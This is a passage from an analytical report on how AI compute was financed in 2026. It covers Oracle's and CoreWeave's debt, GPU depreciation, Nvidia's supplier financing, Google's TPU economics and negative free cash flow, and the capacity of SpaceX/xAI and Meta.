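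CNA reported in *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* that in June Oracle expected to collect 12% of the backlog within twelve months and another 34% in the two years after that. The remaining 54%, about $345 billion, would arrive after the middle of 2029, but Oracle has to pay for most of the chips and buildings well before then.

| | Fiscal 2026 (to May 2026) | Fiscal 2027 (to May 2027) |
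|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.4 billion | At least $90 billion expected |
| Capital expenditure | $55.7 billion | $90–95 billion planned, of which customers should repay $20–25 billion |
| Free cash flow | –$23.7 billion | –$5 billion in the first quarter |
| New debt and shares | $43 billion of debt, $5 billion of shares | About $40 billion planned, including $20 billion of shares already sold |

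Oracle spent $28 billion on capital projects in its first quarter, or $18 billion after deducting customers' advance payments, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's September call with analysts. Without that $10 billion from customers, free cash flow would have been about minus $15 billion. By the end of August, Oracle owed $125 billion and had $36 billion in cash.

At its investor day on 28 October, Oracle (2026) said that capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028, and to reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. It also promised to raise no more than another $20 billion from capital markets through fiscal 2030, half in debt and half in shares. Investors had worried that Oracle would keep needing larger sums, and its shares rose more than 8%.

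The $20 billion was the part of June's $40 billion that Oracle had not yet raised, and finance chief Hilary Maxson called it "the final amount needed", according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. The figure was not a cut in the current year's plan. The limit excludes refinancing, customers' prepayments and vendor financing, in which a supplier lets Oracle pay later. Oracle counts vendor financing as debt in its own measure of borrowing, so its debts could grow by more than the limit.

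The plan depends heavily on OpenAI paying on time. If OpenAI's $300 billion is spread evenly over five years, Oracle should receive $60 billion a year. If OpenAI paid a quarter less than that, Oracle would lose $15 billion a year, half the free cash flow it has promised for fiscal 2029. Oracle's costs would fall little, because it would already have bought the chips by then.

Oracle has so far turned a growing part of its backlog into working capacity. In the quarter to August it delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 GPUs, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. Six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, were complete, and OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter, which lifted its backlog to $664 billion (Oracle, 2026). By then it expected to turn about half of that into revenue within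 three years.

OpenAI's contracts with Oracle cover 6 gigawatts, most of which was still in development in September (鲍 and 张, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*). Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts for all its customers and have more than 10 gigawatts by May 2028 (聯合新聞網, *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, 2026). Analysts asked in September about possible delays in New Mexico, where Oracle still needed an air permit, and in Wisconsin. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, replied that neither site would affect its forecasts for fiscal 2027. His answer did not cover fiscal 2028, when Oracle needs the rent for free cash flow to turn positive.

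### CoreWeave's interest bill

CoreWeave is much smaller than Oracle and has no software business to fall back on. In the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave (2026) had revenue of $3.66 billion and an operating profit of $207 million, but paid $846 million in interest. Its net loss was $709 million. (Fakti gives the loss as $709 billion, which should be millions.)

CoreWeave plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times the revenue it expects for the year. Its debt rose by $11.8 billion in the third quarter to about $47 billion, according to *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026), a financial blog post republished by Freedom Bunker. CoreWeave could show lenders a backlog of $132.5 billion, more than six years of sales at the run rate it expects in December. But it can collect that money only if it delivers the capacity and keeps it working.

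CoreWeave expects its interest payments to rise to between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter. Its annual forecast implies adjusted operating profit of about $800 million for that quarter, up from $379 million in the third. Interest would then exceed adjusted operating profit by around $300 million, down from $467 million. The company doesn't expect an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028.

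Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, put CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at 2 to 3%, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave's debt costs 7.9% on average, so at that return it would lose money on everything it borrowed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a company growing this fast, because about $9 billion of its equipment is still under construction and earns nothing. CoreWeave also raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter.

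The interest rates on CoreWeave's loans depend on its customers' credit. In March 2026 it borrowed $8.5 billion against chips and against contracts worth at least $19 billion, reportedly signed by Meta (Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026)). Moody's, a credit-rating agency, rated the loan A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it was the first investment-grade loan secured on such chips and a customer contract. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion* reports a fixed rate of about 5.9% and says the debt is non-recourse, meaning lenders can claim the chips and the contract but not CoreWeave's other assets.

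Two months later CoreWeave (2026) borrowed $3.1 billion against two other customer contracts, and Moody's rated that loan Ba2, five steps lower. Investors charged far more to lend without security. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2031 yielded more than 15% in November, according to Freedom Bunker. Some of the gap between that yield and the March loan's rate comes from the worse market, but lenders to the Meta project were also relying mainly on Meta, rather than CoreWeave, to pay.

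### What an old chip is worth

CoreWeave deducts a charge for the wear of its equipment when calculating adjusted operating profit. The charge was about $1.9 billion in the third quarter, based on the difference between that profit and the company's adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It depends on how long CoreWeave assumes the equipment will last. If CoreWeave assumes six years, as Alphabet does, shortening the period to four would raise the charge by half and turn the adjusted operating profit of $379 million into a loss of about $560 million, without changing cash flow.

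Recent rental renewals support the longer life. Magouyrk said Oracle renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in the summer quarter at 20% above the old price, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company was re-renting older chips for 30 to 50% more than in their original contracts, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) describes the same range as an increase since the previous quarter. The Gulf News version is less likely, because market rents for an H100 rose only 35% over most of the year.

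However, companies bought far fewer AI chips four years ago than they do now, and the contracts for those chips came up for renewal during a shortage. The 300,000 GPUs that Oracle delivered in one quarter may need new customers around 2030, when they will compete with much better chips and with millions of others the same age.

CoreWeave will have a smaller exposure to GPU rental prices in 2027. Agrawal expects about 130,000 of its GPUs to become available for new contracts and to bring in roughly $4 billion a year at current rates, which works out at $3.50 per chip-hour. If rents fell back to the $1.95 that Anthropic paid in 2024, the same chips would bring in $2.2 billion.

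### Late data centres and dearer debt

In the autumn of 2026, companies that rent GPUs to Microsoft delivered some capacity late, which left its third-quarter capital expenditure and finance leases about $5 billion below plan. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that some of this spending will move into the first half of 2027. Although the shortfall did not reflect weaker demand, CoreWeave and Nebius shares fell about 5% in after-hours trading. Delays also postpone rental income while interest builds up on the loans that financed the sites.

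Microsoft did not say which suppliers were late. CoreWeave raised the lower end of its capital spending forecast because it expected to deliver equipment sooner than planned, so most of the delays may have been at other suppliers.

Borrowing also became harder. In November, traders were certain that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, according to TradingPedia's *CoreWeave Surges 14% on Strong Earnings and Guidance Hike* (2026). Even if all of CoreWeave's debt had variable rates, a quarter-point rise would add only about $120 million a year to its interest. Investors' fear of default was a much bigger problem. Freedom Bunker put the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt at more than 11% of the insured amount each year. If lenders recovered 40% after a default, that price would imply about an 18% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because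 insurers also want to be paid for taking the risk.

CoreWeave's shares fell about 42% in the month before its results on 10 November. Shares in IREN, another neocloud, also fell 42% in a month, and its net debt had risen from $216 million to $4.4 billion. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with neoclouds, wrote in late October that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centres. He expected many of the 200 or more neoclouds to fail or merge.

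CoreWeave responded that it would issue no more unsecured debt at current yields and did not need to. An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) still called the company "a structurally challenged business", but its shares rose nearly 20% the day after the results.

Musk's claim did not hold for loans backed by strong contracts. At a later investor event, Agrawal said CoreWeave was marketing another secured loan at 3.25 points above SOFR, or 7 to 7.5% in total. That is 2.25 points less than it agreed to pay in August, although the new loan had not yet closed and different contracts may back the two loans.

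CoreWeave is also borrowing from its own customers. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that the company received $2.1 billion of customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow. It expected another $9 billion of prepayments and deposits by about February, but its free cash flow was minus $7.5 billion in the third quarter alone. Agrawal said that CoreWeave would need less than $5 billion of new money at parent level to deliver its existing backlog for 2027, assuming it signed no more contracts. New contracts would require more money unless those customers also paid in advance.

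### When the chipmaker provides the money

Suppliers can provide financing too. A chipmaker can buy shares in a customer, guarantee its debts, let it pay later or promise to rent any capacity the customer can't sell. Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and OpenAI.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $2 billion in a neocloud, which borrows another $8 billion and spends $7 billion of the total on the chipmaker's products. At Nvidia's profit margins, those chips cost about $1.9 billion to make, so the chipmaker earns $5.1 billion on the sale. If the neocloud fails and its shares become worthless, the chipmaker is still $3.1 billion ahead. A bank that lent to the same neocloud would have earned only interest, so the chipmaker has reason to finance customers that a careful bank would refuse. Its sales can then look like independent demand even though it paid for part of them.

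But in a shortage, if somebody else would have bought the chips anyway, the chipmaker gains no extra sales and loses its $2 billion. In 2026 Nvidia could sell everything it made, so it didn't need to prop up sales. It had other reasons to invest, such as supporting customers that are less likely than Google or Amazon to design their own chips. Its money may also have paid for capacity that people wanted but banks considered too risky to finance.

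One way to tell these two explanations apart is to see what happens when Nvidia reduces its support. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent about $6 billion of CoreWeave's capacity, which CoreWeave could take back for other customers. According to Agrawal, CoreWeave has now reassigned all of it to them. Nvidia owns less than 10% of CoreWeave and does not currently guarantee any of its data centres.

That is good evidence of real demand for CoreWeave's chips, as long as Nvidia didn't also fund the new customers. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, a CoreWeave customer, so some of the money may still have come from Nvidia. But financial institutions account for more than 10% of CoreWeave's backlog, and companies with investment-grade ratings and other business customers account for more than three-quarters of its committed capital spending through 2027. Most of these customers do not need Nvidia's money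 to pay CoreWeave.

The evidence is much weaker for the Ohio campus that Nvidia is backing for OpenAI, because no other tenant has yet had to take over that capacity. It would be a bad sign if Nvidia had to rent back large amounts of capacity, or if its guarantees kept growing while rents on older chips fell. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, has said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of the company's spending in 2027. Supplier financing may therefore grow again just as a lot of new capacity arrives.

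### Why a developer needs a landlord with good credit

A signed contract gives a developer computing power only if the supplier can pay for the chips. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic added this risk to its share prospectus in November, warning that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lost their financing or had to pay more for it.

OpenAI and Oracle are exposed to each other. If doubts about OpenAI's revenue made borrowing more expensive for Oracle, it might build data centres more slowly, leaving OpenAI with fewer chips to earn that revenue.

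A developer with cash can reduce the risk by paying in advance or supplying its own chips. About $75 billion of Oracle's backlog in May and most of the contracts it signed over the summer involved one of these arrangements. Anthropic can afford this after its listing, but most start-ups cannot.

Start-ups also compete for capacity with customers that are cheaper for a landlord to serve. Agrawal said potential customers wanted more than ten times the capacity CoreWeave had left to sell for 2027, so the company can be selective. In the earlier example, a landlord that borrowed at 6% to serve a company like Meta and at 9.5% to serve an AI laboratory would have to charge the laboratory nearly 6% more to earn the same profit. If lenders financed only 70% of the $10 billion of equipment needed to serve the laboratory, the landlord would also have to raise $3 billion elsewhere, at a time when CoreWeave's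 unsecured bonds yielded more than 15%.

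## Google: dividing its own chips between research, products and customers

Google owns data centres and designs its own AI chips, both paid for mostly by its search business, so it doesn't need to rent compute from another company. At the end of 2025 it owned more AI compute than any other company, but it still ran short in 2026. It has to divide its chips between its researchers, its own products and its cloud customers, some of which are competitors. By that autumn it was also spending more on capacity than its businesses brought in.

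Only part of Google's computing capacity goes to its frontier models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, and that Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, was using perhaps a third of that capacity.

### What a TPU saves

Google has used its tensor processing units (TPUs) in its own data centres since 2015. Each chip is built around large grids of simple multipliers that pass numbers directly from one to the next, so the chip fetches data from memory less often. This design suits AI models, which need to multiply large tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are more flexible, and more developers outside Google know how to write software for them.

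Google decides how its TPUs should work, Broadcom helps turn the design into something a factory can make, and TSMC manufactures the chips. TPUs also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Google therefore waits in the same queues as Nvidia, but it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them.

Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the cost of a TPU, but Nvidia's margin allows a rough estimate of how much Google saves by using TPUs instead of buying from Nvidia. Equipment that Nvidia sells for $100 costs it about $27.50 to produce. If Google could get equally capable TPUs at that cost, it would save 72.5%. But Broadcom also has to make a profit, and if that profit were half of what Google paid, Google would pay $55 and save 45%.

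The saving on a whole data centre is smaller because chips, by David Cahn's rule of thumb, account for only about half the cost. Google would save about 23%, or 36% if Broadcom charged nothing for its work. Google also has to pay its own chip designers. The estimate assumes that a TPU does as much work as an Nvidia chip that costs the same to produce. If it doesn't, the saving could be higher or lower.

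Google does not save money on the Nvidia chips it rents from SpaceX. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects using other companies' cloud capacity to reduce profit margins in the near term.

### Researchers, subscribers and Meta

When customers are waiting for capacity, using it for research costs Google the revenue it would have earned from them, which is more than the cost of providing the capacity. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Alphabet's call with analysts. At that margin, Google gives up $100 in revenue when its researchers use capacity that costs $64 to provide. The figure for AI chips may be quite different, because the margin is an average over everything Google Cloud sells.

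The conflict over compute may have contributed to a leading researcher leaving Google. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal report that describes these events, *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (republished by Hindustan Times), doesn't say that the cut caused him to leave.

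The same report describes wider disagreement at Google, citing people familiar with the matter. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he became its chairman in August, was frustrated that long-term research received too little compute. Google has a formal process for dividing capacity, but co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves compute to projects he considers important, so research teams can't be sure of keeping the compute they were allocated.

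In March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to AI Central, which does not name its sources. Meta used Gemini to moderate content and detect scams because it did these jobs better than Meta's own Llama models. The shortfall disrupted several of Meta's internal projects, and Meta told employees to use fewer tokens. It then moved moderation and safety work to Muse Spark, a newer model of its own.

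Meta now has less need for Gemini, so Google may have lost future sales as well as those it turned down in March. Google's own shortage is enough to explain that decision, even though Meta is a competitor.

Google was also rationing its subscribers' use of Gemini. It had limited the number of prompts a subscriber could send, but switched to a system that also considers the complexity of the requests and the length of the conversation. Under the old system, 50 quick questions counted the same as 50 long programming tasks, which could need far more computing. The new limits free up chips mainly by restricting heavy users, who may be the most likely to pay for Claude or ChatGPT instead.

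Google's service for developers who build on its models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, 4.6 times the 7 billion that Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion* gives for a year earlier. Amin Vahdat's target of doubling serving capacity every six months would have increased capacity fourfold in a year. Token use and capacity are not directly comparable because some tokens take more compute than others, but Google was still short of capacity in October. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that developers' use of the new Gemini 4 Argon model had grown 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3, even with limited compute.

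### Why Google sells chips to Anthropic

Google agreed to supply TPUs to Anthropic while limiting its own subscribers' usage. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033, mostly for capacity that Google has not yet delivered. Because the contract is take-or-pay, Google can order more chips from its suppliers than it would for Gemini alone. Gemini loses chips only if those suppliers cannot fill the larger order, which was a real risk in 2026, when TSMC's packaging lines were full.

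Google also owns part of Anthropic. Alphabet's private investments, mainly a stake that Bloomberg has identified as being in Anthropic, gained $77.4 billion in the second quarter and about $3 billion in the third, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. The second-quarter gain, though only on paper, was almost twice Alphabet's third-quarter operating profit, and it shows how much Google can benefit when Anthropic does well. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google gets some of the money back through its shares and Anthropic's chip payments. The stake protects Google much less if demand for AI falls everywhere, because Anthropic's shares would lose value just as it became less able to pay for chips.

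Each TPU costs less when Google makes more of them. If a new generation costs $2 billion to design, the design adds $2,000 to the cost of each chip when Google makes one million, but only about $670 when it makes three million. Having more outside users also means more software is written for TPUs, which makes the chips easier to rent to someone else if a customer leaves.

Slower growth in its advertising business gives Google another reason to sell computing power. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*, then 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Cloud growth rose from 63% to 82% to 103% over the same period. Searches are increasing quickly, but Google earns less from those in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, than from ordinary ones.

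Google now sells complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres, and expects these sales to rise sharply in 2027. Google doesn't have to provide the building or electricity for these systems, but it still gives up scarce chips. Some buyers can return the systems at a price set in advance, so Alphabet may have to buy back up to $6.6 billion of them.

### How firm the backlog is

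Google Cloud's backlog reached $560.8 billion at the end of September 2026, 3.6 times its level a year earlier. (Alphabet's total of $567.7 billion includes a small amount from outside cloud.) Google expects to turn slightly more than 55% of the cloud backlog into revenue within two years. That is about $154 billion a year, compared with annualised third-quarter revenue of $123 billion. Google would therefore need few new contracts to keep its cloud business growing over those two years, provided it can deliver the capacity and its customers can pay.

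But the backlog depends heavily on a few customers. If all of Anthropic's $121.3 billion is in it, Anthropic accounts for about 22%. Another $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a company that Google set up with the investment firm Blackstone and partly owns. Google has promised up to $10 billion of guarantees for Crux's data centres and energy.

The Crux contract also accounted for 36% of the quarter's increase in the backlog. Without it, the backlog would have grown by about 6% instead of 9%. A contract with a company that Google partly owns and supports is weaker evidence of demand than one with an independent buyer, though Crux may have many customers of its own.

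### Spending more than the business brings in

Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled in a year while its cash from operations fell.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $48.4 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.5 billion |
| First, 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
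| Second, 2026 | $39.0 billion | $44.9 billion | –$5.9 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion |

The table is based on *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) and, for the second quarter's free cash flow, on CNA. The other cash figures for the middle three quarters come from subtracting known quarters from totals for longer periods. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time in its 22 years as a public company.

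Alphabet's operating profit still rose 30% in the third quarter because the company spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life in its accounts. It deducted only $8.4 billion for depreciation in a quarter when it spent $51.4 billion on new assets. Depreciation had grown 49% in a year, and it will keep rising as the new equipment comes into use.

Most of the third-quarter shortfall came from two other payments, a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion of added inventory, which IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* links to TPU sales. Without these two payments, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion. The fine will not recur. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that all the TPU inventory was for signed contracts, so customers should pay for it later.

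However, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance for 2026. Even if cash from operations recovered to about $51 billion, it would be $12 billion to $22 billion short. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

Alphabet has been able to raise the money easily so far. It issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, more than four times the shortfall. Saran (2026), in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments*, reported that Alphabet's debt had grown from $16 billion to $100 billion by July. After the results, its share price fell 12.64% in a day. At the lower price, it would have to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same $12.4 billion.

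Alphabet's future obligations are growing faster than its cloud backlog. Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*, reported purchase commitments of $811 billion at the end of June. Three months later they had reached $924.4 billion, an increase of $113 billion that was more than twice the growth in the backlog. The commitments equal about four and a half years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, but they also include electricity and video rights, and some payments fall after 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started.

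Alphabet also has up to $98.5 billion of obligations that it must meet only in certain circumstances. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, and El Espectador give amounts that add up to this total.

| Obligation | Most Alphabet could owe |
|---|---|
| Guarantees already signed for other companies' data-centre leases | $48.0 billion |
| Further lease guarantees it has promised | $27.7 billion |
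| Guarantees for partners' purchases of power equipment | $16.2 billion |
| Buying back TPU systems | $6.6 billion |

A lease guarantee from Google lets a smaller company rent a data centre because the building's lenders can rely on Google's credit. If the tenant stops paying, Google pays the rent and takes over the space. The space would be useful during a shortage, but tenants are most likely to fail when demand is weak and Google already has spare capacity. In *item1a risk factors*, Alphabet warns that in a downturn it may "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

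Alphabet could survive such a downturn much more easily than a neocloud could. It had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. About $75 billion of that was SpaceX shares that it could not sell freely. The remaining $190 billion was almost twice the maximum it could owe on the guarantees and buybacks. But a downturn would reduce cloud revenue while payments for the $924.4 billion of purchases continued to fall due. Google would then have to borrow more or cut its orders for new chips, even though it designs them itself.

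## xAI and Meta: what large capacity did and did not buy

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and Meta each built enormous computing capacity before they had a leading model, which makes them a useful test of whether compute decides who leads. By September 2026, neither had the best model, though both were close. Meta had released a disappointing model in 2025 despite being one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, was earning most of its AI revenue by renting out computing capacity, mainly to competitors.

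### How xAI built Colossus so quickly

xAI avoided much of the usual wait for a building and a grid connection. In 2024 it took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and filled it with 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 122 days, according to the newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. This became Colossus, its first large data centre. The second, Colossus 2, came online in 91 days, while a new 100-megawatt data centre normally takes about two years, according to *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*.

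xAI installed dozens of gas turbines to generate electricity at its Memphis data centres. The Next Web describes the turbines as unregulated and reports that the company has disclosed another $2.8 billion of turbine purchases. xAI also spent $697 million over two years on Tesla batteries, which help meet peaks in the chips' power demand. A developer that had to rely on the grid, or faced stricter rules on turbines, could not have moved as fast.

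It also took a lot of money. The table shows SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X. The first three rows come from the share prospectus that SpaceX filed in May 2026. The last row combines figures from Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*.

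| Period | AI capital expenditure | Operating result | Computing capacity at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | –$1.6 billion | 0.3 GW |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | –$6.4 billion | 0.8 GW |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | –$2.5 billion | 1.0 GW |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion | Profit | 1.7 GW |

Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, more than half of SpaceX's total.

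Building quickly also makes forecasting easier. A company that can open a data centre in four months can put off deciding whether to build until it has a fairly good idea of next year's demand, although it still has to wait for the chips.

### Where Grok and Muse Spark stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. It replaces some of the tests from time to time, so scores from different versions are not comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scored 59 in July 2026 and 47 in September. The score fell because the September figure is from version 4.3 of the index, which has harder tests.

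Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives these scores for July, all from the same version.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceX | 54 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 |

The highest score was 60, and the top three models, with Kimi K3 in third place, were within three points of each other. Grok scored 54 and Muse Spark scored 51.

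Both companies then improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in August that Grok 4.6 had gained five points at the same price, which would put it at 59. Consistent with that score, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 was essentially even with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

In September, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48 on version 4.3 of its tests, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 had scored eight points below the same OpenAI model. The change of tests may explain some of that improvement, but probably not all of it. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both scored 53.

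In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta as the third-best laboratory, followed by SpaceX, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Google. At first sight this supports the idea that compute decides who leads. OpenAI and Anthropic had more computing power at the end of 2025 than Meta, and Meta had more than SpaceX. But Google DeepMind had almost as much as OpenAI and came seventh, behind two Chinese developers that almost certainly had far less. (Google released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, a few weeks later.)

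Despite a good index score and SpaceX's frontier-scale computing capacity, Grok is not yet a large business. SpaceX's AI revenue, which includes X, was $3.2 billion in 2025, compared with $13.1 billion at OpenAI. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, and many of them were presumably already on X.

### Why SpaceX rents chips to its competitors

In late March 2026 Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, visited Musk at xAI's offices in California to negotiate a lease, Hindustan Times reports. Musk had criticised Anthropic in public, but by May the two companies had a deal for about 325,000 GPUs. In June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for another 110,000. The two deals cover about 435,000 chips, more than half of the 770,000 that *xAI's Colossus Cluster* counts at the Memphis sites.

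SpaceX may have had more chips than it needed. It said in its original prospectus that the Anthropic deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity". In the *S-1/A*, an amended version, the phrase became "a portion of the compute capacity". SpaceX also said that it had enough left for its own models and was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The original wording is fairly good evidence of idle chips, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate how much of its equipment is unused.

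Saleem, writing for the technology site Wccftech, says that xAI was barely using its capacity, and suggests that the mixture of chip types in Colossus made it awkward to use. Okafor cites an internal memo that reportedly shows Grok using 11% of the infrastructure. If the figure means utilisation, 11% would be poor, but every chip could still have been busy.

The share listing is another possible reason. SpaceX went public in June, hoping to raise about $75 billion, and announced the Google deal a week before trading was due to begin, according to The Next Web. It was also using up cash. It spent $10.1 billion on capital projects in the three months to the end of March, when it had $23.7 billion left in cash and short-term securities. But the leases can't have brought in much before the listing, because Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June and Google's full payments began only in October.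 They helped mainly by giving investors future revenue to count on. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

SpaceX may also earn more by renting out its chips than by using them for Grok. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus gave a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two Colossus 2 clusters, a figure that has been widely quoted. It calculates that Anthropic's rent would repay the investment in less than a month, a return that looks almost unbelievable.

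That cost almost certainly leaves out the chips. At $2.7 million per megawatt, a gigawatt would cost $2.7 billion, but SpaceX's AI business spent $26.5 billion on capital projects from 2023 to March 2026 to reach 1 gigawatt. Anthropic's chips probably need 300 to 500 megawatts, which at SpaceX's rate would have cost $8 billion to $13 billion. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, so the payback period is more like six to eleven months, before electricity and other running costs. That is still very fast for equipment that can be rented out for years.

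SpaceX's actions after the listing fit this last explanation best. It no longer urgently needed a story for investors, but it kept renting out chips and started building many more. AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than nine times what it was a year earlier. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that SpaceX expects to have around 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and to add another 10 in 2027. If SpaceX only wanted to fill spare space, it would not plan such a large expansion unless it expected Grok to need most of it. SpaceX was probably able to sign the first deal because it had spare capacity, and wanted more deals because the rents were high.

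The 2027 plan looks too ambitious for its budget. Hargreaves Lansdown puts the cost of a gigawatt at $30 billion to $50 billion, so 10 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $500 billion. SpaceX plans capital spending of $278 billion that year, which also has to pay for rockets and satellites. Leasing could close some of the gap. In October SpaceX said that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy chips and servers and lease them to it, with total principal payments of about $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026).

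The business also depends heavily on Anthropic, which probably provided about two-thirds of its AI revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic and Google will both soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX can use the same clause to take chips back for Grok, but Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers could also use it to leave once they find cheaper capacity.

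Renting chips to Anthropic also had a less obvious drawback, because it relieved the shortage at a company whose models compete with Grok. SpaceX evidently valued the rent more than what its own researchers would have done with those chips. That decision is hard to reconcile with the simple view that more compute always produces a better model, though the chips also have to earn revenue in time to meet loan payments.

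### Meta after Llama 4

Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Many developers found the models weaker than they expected from Meta's published scores. Meta also drew criticism for entering an experimental version, tuned for conversation, in a popular public ranking.

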